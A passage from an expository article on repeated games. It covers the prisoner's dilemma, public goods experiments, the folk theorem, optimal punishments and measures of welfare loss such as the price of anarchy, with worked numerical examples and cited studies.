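# Inefficient Equilibria in Repeated Games and Whether Social Norms Can Bring Play Closer to Pareto Efficiency

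## Repeated games and the welfare lost in equilibrium

A repeated game models a relationship in which the same players face the same decision again and again, and each can base today's choice on what happened before. Economists apply such models to firms that set prices in one market year after year, villagers who share the upkeep of a well, and buyers and sellers on an online marketplace. In each setting, people who pursue their own interests can settle into a pattern of behaviour that leaves them all worse off than some other pattern would. Game theorists study how large that loss is and whether it can be reduced without outside enforcement. One possible remedy is a social norm, which consists of a shared rule for behaviour in a population and the expected response to those who break it.

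### The stage game and the prisoner's dilemma

The stage game is the game that the players play once in each period. It consists of the players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The two conditions are largely unrelated, because the test for a Nash equilibrium considers changes by one player at a time and so leaves out improvements that require two or more players to change together.

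The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case in which equilibrium and efficiency come apart. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the normalised version that Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, uses, mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays each 0. A player who defects on a cooperator receives 1 + g, and the cooperator receives −ℓ, so g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. With g and ℓ both equal to 1, the payoffs (player 1's first) are:

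| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Wolitzky also requires g to be smaller than 1 + ℓ, which guarantees that two cooperators earn more in total than an exploiter and a victim (here, 2 against 1).

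### Adding up payoffs over time

A player in a repeated game receives a stream of payoffs, and the theory needs to turn that stream into a single number. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff two periods away carries the weight δ², and so on. Multiplying the weighted sum by 1 − δ gives the average discounted payoff, which is on the same scale as the payoffs of the stage game:

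(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

Here u₁ is the payoff in the first period, u₂ the payoff in the second, and so on. A player who gets 1 in every period has an average of 1, while a player who gets 1 in the first period and nothing afterwards has an average of 1 − δ. At δ = 0.9, a single gain of 1 in the first period is worth as much as an extra 0.1 in every period.

The same number can also represent uncertainty about how long the relationship will last. If the game continues after each period with probability 0.9, the players can expect an average of nine more periods after the current one, however many they have already played. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, distinguishes this from a game that will end at an uncertain time before a known date. In that game, the maximum time remaining shrinks as play continues, and the game behaves like one with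 a fixed last round.

### What players can reach and what they can secure

If we plot player 1's average payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma are the points (1, 1), (2, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 2). By moving among these outcomes over time, patient players can come as close as they like to any point in between. The feasible payoffs therefore fill the quadrilateral with these points as its corners.

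Only part of that figure is relevant to self-interested players, because none of them has to accept less than their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst player 2 can do to player 1 is defect, and player 1's best reply is also to defect, so player 1's minmax payoff is 0. No Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less than the minmax payoff, since the player could do at least that well by switching to the best available reply in every period.

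Holding a player to the minmax payoff sometimes requires the opponent to randomise. In one of Rasmusen's examples, a player can take a sure payoff of 0 or choose between two gambles, each of which pays 1 against one of the opponent's two actions and −2 against the other. If the opponent always plays the same action, the player picks the gamble that pays 1. But when the opponent chooses by tossing a coin, both gambles are worth −0.5 on average, so the player takes the sure 0. Wolitzky's definition therefore allows the punishers to randomise.

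A payoff pair is individually rational if each player gets at least their minmax payoff, which is 0 here. The feasible pairs that meet this condition form a kite-shaped region with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5). The efficient frontier consists of the region's two outer edges, one from (0, 1.5) to (1, 1) and the other from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0). The equilibrium of the one-shot game is at (0, 0), the corner farthest from the frontier, where each player gets the lowest individually rational payoff.

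Points inside the kite correspond to partial success. For example, if the players take turns exploiting each other, each averages about 0.5, which is more than they would get from permanent defection but only half of what they would get from steady cooperation.

### A public goods game

Larger groups face a similar problem when they pay for something that all of them enjoy. Experimenters study it with the public goods game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran, four people each receive 20 tokens per period and decide simultaneously how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 of a token to each of the four, including the person who contributed it. Someone who contributes c tokens therefore earns

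20 − c + 0.4 × (total contributions of the group).

A contributed token costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4, a private loss of 0.6. The other three people gain 1.2 between them, so the group turns 1 token into 1.6. Each person therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. The only Nash equilibrium of the stage game thus loses 12 tokens per person in every period, or 48 for the group.

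Free riding is tempting. If the other three players contribute all their tokens, a lone free rider keeps 20 tokens and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 more, for a total of 44, while the contributors earn 24 each. The minmax payoff is 20 because the other three can withhold their contributions but can't take a person's own tokens.

### Why repetition alone removes no loss

People who meet repeatedly may do better than this, but repetition does not guarantee it. Suppose every member of the group plans to contribute nothing in every period, whatever the others have done. A contribution today then has no effect on anyone's behaviour tomorrow. Anyone who contributes a token loses 0.6 of it now and gains nothing later, so nobody has a reason to depart from the plan.

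The argument holds after any history of play, including one in which somebody has just contributed generously. The plans therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that they remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. The argument doesn't depend on how patient the players are, so the result is the same at δ = 0.99 as at δ = 0.1. It also holds for any stage game. If all players repeat a one-shot equilibrium regardless of the past, no player's action today can change what the others do later, so each does best by maximising today's payoff, which the one-shot equilibrium action already does.

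Repeating a game can add new equilibria while preserving the one-shot equilibrium. According to the folk theorem, patient players who observe one another well can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above their minmax levels, from full efficiency down to outcomes barely better than permanent defection. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) observe in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that one can take this as good news, because cooperation becomes possible, or as bad news, because the worst equilibrium may be worse than any equilibrium of the one-shot game.

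The pessimist's point does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game above, because their one-shot equilibria already hold everyone to the minmax payoff. But it does apply to the prisoner's dilemma if each player can also give up 1 of their own payoff to destroy 2 of the other's. Nobody would do this in a single round, so the equilibrium payoff stays at 0. The minmax payoff, however, drops to −2, because an opponent can now defect and destroy in every period. Two patient players could then get stuck in a feud in which each attacks the other every second period, for an average of about −1.5 each, because each expects a still harsher response to stopping.

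If everyone knows which round is the last, repetition does not even add the good equilibria. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma will defect in the final round because no later rounds remain to be affected. Behaviour in the second-to-last round then cannot influence what follows, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rasmusen shows that in every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, not only the subgame perfect one, players defect in each round they actually reach. Fehr and Gächter told their subjects that the game would last exactly ten periods. If players in that game are selfish and rational, and know this about each other, they are predicted to contribute nothing in any period.

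### Efficient, large and fair are different things

Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma player 1 cooperates in every period, while player 2 cooperates in odd periods and defects in even ones. At δ = 0.9, player 1's discounted average payoff is about 0.05 and player 2's is about 1.47. This outcome is Pareto efficient because any change that helps one player must hurt the other. Both players also receive more than their minmax payoff of 0. But their payoffs total only about 1.53, compared with 2 if both always cooperate, and player 2 gets nearly all of it.

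The lone free rider in the public goods game is a similar case. Payoffs of 44 for the free rider and 24 for each of the others are Pareto efficient, because nobody can earn more than 44 and the free rider earns that much only if the other three contribute everything. The group's total is 116 tokens, 12 short of the 128 that full contribution yields. Moving to full contribution would give three people 8 more tokens each and the free rider 12 fewer. Someone who cares about the total or about equality would recommend the move, but someone who looks only for Pareto improvements could not.

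Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, separate these standards according to what the payoffs mean. If payoffs only express which outcomes a player prefers, an analyst can do little more than make Pareto comparisons. If they measure something concrete, such as money or travel time, the analyst can choose an objective for the group. The utilitarian objective is the sum of the players' payoffs, and the egalitarian objective is the payoff of the player who fares worst. Mutual cooperation is best on both in the prisoner's dilemma. This is one reason the game is a convenient example, but it can also mislead, because the two objectives favour different outcomes in many other games.

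### Three gaps, and how to measure them

"The welfare lost in equilibrium" can refer to several distances from the efficient frontier. The distance to the worst equilibrium measures how much welfare can be lost even if everyone behaves rationally and anticipates the others correctly. The distance to the best equilibrium is the loss that remains when players coordinate as well as their incentives permit. A third distance is to what people actually do, which may not be an equilibrium.

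Computer scientists have standard names for two of these comparisons. The price of anarchy is the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the value of the optimal outcome, for whatever objective the analyst has chosen. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues coined the second term in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, a study of how self-interested users would share the cost of a network. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and an inefficient equilibrium gives a ratio below 1 for payoffs that players want to maximise or above 1 for costs that they want to minimise.

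The price of anarchy can be much higher than the price of stability, as an example adapted from Roughgarden and Tardos shows. Ten travellers share a start and a destination and can take either of two roads. One road costs 10 in total and the other slightly more than 1, and the users of a road split its cost equally. If all ten take the expensive road, each pays 1. A traveller who switched alone would pay the full cost of the cheap road, slightly more than 1, so nobody switches. If all ten take the cheap road, each pays slightly more than 0.1, and again nobody wants to switch. The price of anarchy is therefore close to 10, and the price of stability is 1.

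The one-shot public goods game has only one equilibrium, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 80/128, or 0.625. If the game is repeated indefinitely and players are patient enough, full contribution also becomes an equilibrium, which raises the price of stability to 1. The price of anarchy stays at 0.625 because nobody contributing is still an equilibrium.

A social norm, as a shared expectation about how to behave, could in principle move a group from a bad equilibrium to a better one without changing anyone's payoffs. But if even the best equilibrium falls short of the Pareto frontier, selfish players will not close the remaining gap by agreeing on what to expect. The game itself has to change, for example in what the players can observe or how much they value the future.

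Ratios of this kind are a weak basis for comparing different games because adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratio without changing any player's incentives. In the normalised prisoner's dilemma, total payoffs are 0 in equilibrium and 2 at the optimum, for a ratio of 0. Adding 1 to every payoff changes the ratio to 2/4.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran into the same difficulty when they compared 360 versions of the public goods game. If the project doubles contributions, a group in which nobody contributes earns half the maximum. If the project quadruples them, such a group earns a quarter of the maximum, despite behaving in exactly the same way. Their solution is normalised efficiency:

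(group earnings − earnings under universal defection) ÷ (earnings under universal cooperation − earnings under universal defection).

Normalised efficiency is 0 under universal defection and 1 under universal cooperation in every version of the game. If each person in the four-person game contributes 5 of their 20 tokens, each earns 23. The plain ratio is 23/32, or 0.72, which looks high given that people contributed only a quarter of their tokens. Normalised efficiency is 3/12, or 0.25. In a game of this form, normalised efficiency always equals the share of the endowment that the group contributes, as long as players can neither punish nor reward each other.

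When players can directly affect each other's earnings, scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A group scores below 0 if it contributes nothing and spends tokens on punishment, and above 1 if it contributes everything and also hands out rewards worth more than they cost. Since 0 is the score for universal defection without punishment, the worst equilibrium can score below 0. The players in the feud described earlier, for example, would score −1.5.

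On this scale, Alsobay and colleagues found that groups without a punishment option averaged 0.71 in a first wave of experiments and 0.72 in a second. These groups missed about 29 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, a substantial loss, but much less than theory predicts for selfish players in a game with a known last round. The averages pool very different conditions, though. Some groups could chat or reward each other, and some did not know when the game would end. In Fehr and Gächter's simpler setting, between 53 and 75 percent of subjects without a punishment option contributed nothing in the final period. Actual play can therefore be much more efficient than the best equilibrium theoretically possible for selfish players, or much less efficient than the best one available to patient players, and a single efficiency score does not distinguish between these situations.

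### Who counts as a player

All of these measures cover only the players, and a price cartel shows why that matters. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road buy fuel at 2 per unit, and drivers buy a total of 12 − p units when the price is p. If the stations compete for a single day, each has an incentive to undercut the other until the price falls to 2 and neither makes a profit. If both hold the price at 7, they sell 5 units at a margin of 5 and share a profit of 25. Either station could earn almost the entire 25 for a day by slightly undercutting the other, so they face the same type of dilemma as before. Patient stations can solve it in the same way, with each keeping its price at 7 because it expects undercutting to start a price war.

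Cooperating on a price of 7 is Pareto efficient for the two stations. It maximises their total profit and splits it equally. But it reduces the drivers' gain from buying fuel, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, from 50 to 12.5. Of the 37.5 that drivers lose, the stations capture 25. The other 12.5 is lost because some drivers who would have paid more than the wholesale price no longer buy. A norm against undercutting would therefore close the gap between the stations' equilibrium and their efficient frontier but leave the town as a whole worse off.

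Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, include this harm in their definition of collusion. Under that definition, the players earn more than they would in the one-shot equilibrium, and some third party is worse off than in that equilibrium. They cite the US Department of Justice's August 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords. The department alleged that the software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases across millions of American apartments without explicitly agreeing to fix rents.

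## The folk theorem and why patience makes efficiency possible

The two petrol stations can keep their price at 7 only if each expects a price war to cost it more than a day of undercutting would earn. The folk theorem extends this reasoning to almost any stage game. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew an early version long before anyone published it.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the standard modern version. The theorem covers any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minmax payoff. If all players observe all past actions and the discount factor is close enough to 1, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs. With three or more players, the stage game must also meet a condition on how the players' payoffs are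 related. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is feasible and gives each player more than their minmax payoff, so players who are patient enough can sustain it.

The theorem assumes patience and observation. Together they are sufficient, but players can sometimes sustain some cooperation without them. Fudenberg and Maskin prove, rather than assume, that threats are credible, by constructing punishments that the players would want to carry out. The theorem does not explain why everyone would expect the same equilibrium, or why they would expect the efficient one over the many others. A proof that an equilibrium exists takes for granted that each player has correct expectations about the others. Wolitzky notes that Bowles and Gintis call this the problem of the "missing choreographer".

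### Friedman's result and grim trigger

The simplest credible threat is to return to a one-shot equilibrium. Everyone plays the agreed actions until somebody deviates, and from then on everyone plays the one-shot equilibrium forever. Economists credit *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) with showing that, if the players are patient enough, this threat sustains any feasible payoffs that are better for every player than those of the one-shot equilibrium. Nobody has a reason to back out of the punishment, because repeating a one-shot equilibrium regardless of the past is always an equilibrium of the repeated game.

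To see how much patience this takes, suppose the agreed actions give a player v per period and the one-shot equilibrium gives e. The best possible deviation gives v + d in the period in which it happens. A player who deviates gains d now and loses v − e in every later period. Discounted to the present, these losses add up to

δ(v − e) + δ²(v − e) + δ³(v − e) + … = δ/(1 − δ) × (v − e).

The player therefore has no reason to deviate if

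d ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (v − e).

If δ is the probability that the game continues after each period, the expected number of further periods is δ/(1 − δ). The condition therefore compares the one-time gain from cheating with the expected total loss over those periods.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy is grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, and defect forever afterwards. The deviation gain is g and the loss per period is 1, so the condition becomes g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), or

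δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and with g = 3 it is 3/4. The loss ℓ from cooperating with a defector doesn't appear in the formula, because a player who is certain the other player follows grim trigger never expects to suffer it.

Fudenberg and Maskin use a prisoner's dilemma to show how abruptly the set of equilibria can change. Permanent defection is the only equilibrium when the discount factor is below 1/2, but permanent cooperation also becomes an equilibrium once it reaches 1/2. A small increase in patience can therefore raise the best equilibrium's normalised efficiency from 0 to 1, and further increases don't improve it.

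The formula for the threshold does not include the number of players. In the four-player public goods game, a free rider gains 12 tokens once and then loses 12 tokens per period when contributions stop, so full contribution requires δ ≥ 1/2. If the group grows while each contributed token still becomes 1.6 tokens shared equally among all members, contributors get back less of their own tokens. The threshold therefore rises a little, but it never exceeds 0.625. Wolitzky points out that a larger group needs no extra patience as long as the deviation gain stays bounded and the agreed payoff stays clearly above the one-shot payoff.

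The second of these conditions fails for a price cartel. If n petrol stations share the profit of 25, each earns 25/n per day and can take nearly all of the 25 for one day by undercutting the others. The threshold is then 1 − 1/n, or 0.5 for two stations and 0.9 for ten. This cartel is harder to sustain with more members because each station has a smaller share to lose. Both examples also assume that everyone sees cheating immediately, which is less realistic in larger groups and would not hold if observation were noisy.

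### Why the harshest threats are hard to make credible

The threat of returning to the one-shot equilibrium deters players less when they earn more in that equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium holds both players to their minmax payoffs, but in many other games it leaves them with considerably more. Cooperation then takes more patience than it would under a harsher punishment, and the threat cannot support payoffs between the minmax level and the one-shot equilibrium payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin give the example of two firms that choose how much to produce. Friedman's result does not guarantee that they can sustain the Stackelberg outcome, in which one firm produces as if it could commit first and the other earns less than in the one-shot equilibrium.

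In the classical folk theorem, players threaten any deviator with the harshest punishment available, which is to hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. For patient players, this threat supports any payoffs above the minmax level as a Nash equilibrium. But the punishment may hurt the punishers as much as the offender, in which case they would rather not carry it out.

Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, solved this problem for players who do not discount the future. In their equilibria, the punishment lasts just long enough to wipe out the gain from the deviation. Anyone who refuses to take part is punished next, and so is anyone who refuses to punish the refuser. Fudenberg and Maskin use a two-player example to show why this chain of threats can fail once players discount. Each player gets 1 if both choose C and −1 if both choose D. If only one chooses D, that player gets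 −2 and the other gets 0. A player can hold the other to the minmax payoff of 0 only by choosing D, so the punisher gets −2 per period while the offender can still get 0. The threat against a reluctant punisher must therefore be longer than the original punishment, and the threat that enforces this second punishment must be longer still. With discounting, even an endless punishment imposes only a limited loss, so at some point no threat is strong enough.

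For two players, the solution is to have both punish each other at the same time. After any deviation, each minmaxes the other for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the agreed actions. If either deviates during the punishment, it restarts. The player who deviated earns at most the minmax payoff in that period and delays the return to cooperation, so the punishment never has to get longer.

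### Fudenberg and Maskin's construction

In larger groups, this may not work because the actions that minmax one player can differ from those that minmax another. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore pay the punishers for their trouble. Their equilibrium has three phases:

1. Everyone plays the agreed actions.
2. If player j deviates, the others hold j to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of periods.
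3. Everyone then moves permanently to a new set of actions. These give j less than the original agreement did, while every other player gets a small bonus compared with what they would get if they had been the one punished.

If a player k deviates during the second or third phase, the second phase starts again with k as the target.

The second phase has to be long enough to make the original deviation unprofitable. If a player's minmax payoff is 0, and the player could earn at most 10 by deviating and would get 3 per period after the punishment, then three periods of punishment are enough, provided the player is sufficiently patient. Deviating yields at most 10 over four periods, compared with at least 12 from sticking to the agreement.

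The target of a punishment has no reason to resist it, because the others' actions already limit the target to the minmax payoff and any further deviation postpones the third phase. A punisher may lose heavily for a few periods but then receives the bonus forever, while refusing to punish would make that player the next target and permanently forfeit the bonus. A patient enough player therefore prefers to punish, however small the bonus is. The required patience can be extreme, though. If punishing lowers a player's payoff by 15 in total and the bonus is 0.1 per period, it takes at least 150 periods to make up the loss.

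The bonus is the reason for the extra condition on payoffs. With n players, Fudenberg and Maskin require the set of feasible payoffs to have n dimensions, meaning that it must be possible to adjust each player's payoff separately. They show what can go wrong without this condition in a game with three players whose payoffs are always identical. Each chooses one of two actions, and all three get 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, but they also get 0, and nobody can reward them without rewarding the offender equally.

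The worst equilibrium payoff in this game is well above the minmax payoff. However the three players randomize between their two actions, at least two of them each choose the same action with probability at least 1/2. The third can choose that action too and win with probability at least 1/4. Some player can therefore always secure 1/4 in the current period, followed by at least the worst equilibrium payoff, so the worst equilibrium payoff cannot be below 1/4. Efficiency is still possible, since all three choosing the same action is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The failure of the condition rules out only bad outcomes here, but in other games the threat of such outcomes may keep players cooperating.

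Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, showed that full dimensionality can be replaced with a weaker condition, that no two players rank all outcomes, including gambles over them, in the same way. Three people who divide a fixed sum of money violate full dimensionality, because two of their payoffs determine the third. They can still satisfy the weaker condition, because each pair has conflicting interests. Under this condition, each player has a punishment outcome that they like less than the outcomes used to punish the others, which is enough to make punishers afraid of becoming targets. Abreu and colleagues also show that their condition is necessary in games where no two players can be held to their lowest attainable payoffs at once. They correct a small error in the 1986 construction, which overlooked targets on the lower boundary of the feasible set.

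### The harshest credible punishment

These proofs establish what players can achieve when δ is close to 1. At a given lower δ, what they can achieve depends on how severe a credible punishment can be. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, developed a general method for determining this. He describes a strategy profile as an initial path of play together with punishment paths for players who deviate. In the simplest version, each player has one punishment path. Whenever player j deviates from the initial path or from any punishment path, play moves to the start of j's punishment path.

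If any credible punishment deters a player from deviating, the worst equilibrium for that player also does. We can therefore use this equilibrium to punish every deviation by that player, large or small. To find out whether players can sustain an outcome, we only need to check whether these punishments, which Abreu calls an optimal penal code, deter every deviation from it.

An optimal punishment often begins with a short period of very low payoffs and ends with a return to cooperation. The return to cooperation (the carrot) gives the players a reason to accept the low payoffs (the stick). Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) show that players need only punishments of this kind in a wide class of games in which they can also pay each other.

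### A worked example

The prisoner's dilemma itself leaves no room for a harsher punishment, so suppose that we add a destructive action P to the version with g = ℓ = 1. A player who faces P gets −1 from C or D and −2 from P. A player who uses P against C or D gets −1. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | −1, −1 |
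| **Player 1: D** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Player 1: P** | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |

P is worse than D against every action, so nobody would play it in a single round, and mutual defection remains the only one-shot equilibrium. But the minmax payoff drops from 0 to −1, because the best a player can get against P is −1, by playing C or D.

Under grim trigger, cooperation still requires δ ≥ 1/2. Under a stick-and-carrot strategy, both players cooperate until someone deviates, then both play P for one period and return to cooperation. If anyone fails to play P during the punishment, both play P again in the next period.

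A player who defects while the other cooperates gains 1 today. Tomorrow this player gets −2 instead of 1, a loss of 3, and then play returns to what it was before. Defecting brings no net gain if 1 ≤ 3δ, or δ ≥ 1/3.

Players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A player who chooses C or D instead of P gets −1 rather than −2, again a gain of 1. But tomorrow both players then have to play P instead of cooperating, which lowers that player's payoff by 3. Playing P is therefore worthwhile under the same condition, δ ≥ 1/3.

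At δ = 0.4, for example, permanent cooperation has an average value of 1. Defecting against grim trigger is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation. Defecting against the stick-and-carrot strategy is worth only 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−0.8) = 0.88, where −0.8 is the average value of one period of mutual P followed by cooperation. The stick-and-carrot strategy therefore sustains cooperation, even though its punishment lasts only one period.

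No other strategy can sustain permanent cooperation below δ = 1/3, because at 1/3 the punishment already gives a player an average payoff of exactly −1, the minmax payoff, and no equilibrium can give a player less. The example assumes that the players won't agree to skip a punishment that hurts them both. Farrell and Maskin (1989) examine the possibility that they would in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*.

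The same threats can support outcomes that are worse than mutual defection. At δ = 0.4, the players could begin the game with the punishment. If both expect one period of P followed by cooperation, and another period of P whenever anyone refuses, their play is an equilibrium with an average payoff of −0.8.

More patient players can get stuck forever in a feud like the one described earlier. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the players alternate between mutual P and mutual C forever, beginning with P. If anyone deviates, they play P for ten periods and then cooperate, and any further deviation restarts the ten periods. This punishment has an average value of about −0.95, just above the minmax payoff, so the players would carry it out. The alternating path is worth about −0.58 at the start, while refusing to play P in the first period is worth about −0.96, so neither player gains by stopping.

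The option to do harm thus widens the range of equilibria in both directions. It lets less patient players reach full efficiency and lowers the worst possible payoff from 0 to nearly −1. Which effect matters more depends on which equilibrium the players expect.

### Games with a known last round

Backward induction rules out cooperation in a dilemma with a known last round because the stage game has only one equilibrium. As Fudenberg and Maskin note, Benoit and Krishna showed in 1985 that results like the folk theorem can hold in long finite games when the stage game has several equilibria.

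A small change to the game with P shows how. Suppose a player who answers P with C or D now gets −3 instead of −1. Mutual P then becomes a second one-shot equilibrium, because −2 is better than −3. In a two-round game, the players can cooperate in the first round and then play D in the second if both cooperated, getting 0 each, or P if either didn't, getting −2 each. Defecting gains a player 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so cooperation is an equilibrium for δ ≥ 1/2. In a ten-round game, players this patient can cooperate for nine rounds. They lose efficiency only in the last round, and that loss matters less as the game gets longer.

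A little doubt about the other player can have a similar effect even when the one-shot equilibrium is unique. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson proposed this in 1982 to explain cooperation in finite games, and Fudenberg and Maskin generalised it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that each player is committed to grim trigger, whatever the incentives. Take the dilemma with g = ℓ = 1 and no discounting, and assume that nobody has defected so far. A selfish player who defects now earns at most 2 over the rest of the game, since both players will defect from then on. A selfish player who follows grim trigger earns 1 per round if the other is committed to it, and otherwise loses at most 1. With k rounds left, cooperating is worth at least 0.1k − 0.9, which is at least 2 when k is 29 or more.

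Selfish players therefore cooperate until fewer than 29 rounds remain, whether the game lasts a hundred rounds or a thousand. But this result depends heavily on the type of commitment. Fudenberg and Maskin prove for two players that a theorist who chooses the right kind of "crazy" behaviour can obtain nearly any payoffs above the minmax level in a long finite game, however small the probability of that behaviour. Doubts about the other player's rationality thus restore inefficient equilibria as well as efficient ones.

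### How people play when they know the end

Experiments on the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma had long conflicted on whether people learn to defect earlier as they gain experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data on 340 subjects from five earlier experiments and ran a new one. Their participants, undergraduates at New York University, played a game of either four or eight rounds, then repeated it with new partners for a total of 20 or 30 games. Some played an easy version of the dilemma, with g = 1 and ℓ = 1.42, and others played a difficult version with higher values of both.

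If everyone reasoned backwards from the last round, cooperation would be zero in all four conditions. But first-round cooperation rose with experience to nearly 90 percent in the easy eight-round game, and fell quickly to about 20 percent in the difficult four-round game.

A common explanation for more cooperation in longer games is that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this against a different explanation, based on how confident a player has to be in the other. Imagine that a player in a game of H rounds believes that the other follows grim trigger with probability p and always defects otherwise. Following grim trigger then earns pH − (1 − p)ℓ on average, and always defecting earns p(1 + g). The two are equal when

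p = ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g).

In the easy game, this probability is about 0.42 with four rounds and 0.19 with eight. A longer game gives people more time to benefit from mutual cooperation, while the possible loss from trusting a defector stays the same, so they need less confidence to start cooperating.

The payoffs were set so that the required confidence was the same in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40 and 60 percent in both, with no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that length matters mainly because it makes cooperation more valuable.

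Backward induction does describe the direction in which people learn. With experience, most participants settled on threshold strategies, which cooperate as long as the other player does, then defect from a chosen round. The best reply to someone who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so the thresholds tend to move earlier. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Inexperienced players were also learning not to defect at random in the early rounds, which raised overall cooperation for a while. The two trends offset each other to different degrees in different experiments, which accounts for much of the earlier disagreement.

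Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated many more games than the participants had played. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent even after many games, though it was still declining after 1,000. In the other three conditions it soon fell below 10 percent. Few people play the same finite game with a thousand different partners, so the theoretical prediction of no cooperation may be correct in the long run but of little use for predicting what a particular group will do.

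### Refundable deposits

If cooperation fails because the last round has no consequences, players can try to add some. In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) propose letting every player pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary after each round. The intermediary returns the deposits at the end of the game, except to any player who was first to deviate. Payment is voluntary, but the other players treat a missed payment as a deviation and respond by playing the one-shot equilibrium.

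Deposits can sustain cooperation in a three-round dilemma with g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9. Suppose each player deposits 0.2 after the first round and 0.8 after the second, and gets back 1 after the third. Defecting in the last round then gains a player 1 but forfeits the refund of 1, so there is no net gain. In the second round, a player who defects gets 2 and nothing afterwards. A player who cooperates gets 1, deposits 0.8, and expects a payoff of 1 and a refund of 1 in the next round, which are together worth 1.8 today, so the total is also 2. In the first round, cooperating is strictly better, with a value of 2.6 against 2 for defecting. The deposits cost each player about 0.11 because they get the money back later than they paid it. Without deposits, backward induction would leave both players with 0.

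Salizzoni and colleagues prove that in a long enough finite game, this deposit mechanism can sustain any outcome that the threat of the one-shot equilibrium would strictly support in an infinite game. A player can build up a large deposit from many small payments. The total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the discounted cost of the payments stays bounded. Two or three rounds were enough for most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas they examined. The final deposit must be at least as large as the temptation to cheat in the last round, regardless of how long the game is or how patient the players are.

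The players don't have to commit to anything, but the intermediary does. It has to observe everyone's actions, keep the money safe and apply the refund rule as announced. The mechanism therefore relies on a trusted outside party instead of future interaction, and many groups that depend on informal cooperation have no such party.

### Are these equilibria too hard to find?

The folk theorem also assumes that players can work out what to do. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) challenges this assumption for games with three or more players. With two players, a computer can find an equilibrium of the repeated game quickly, because calculating a minmax payoff amounts to solving a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With three players, even approximating the minmax payoff is NP-hard in general, so no fast method exists unless one also exists for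 a large class of famously difficult problems.

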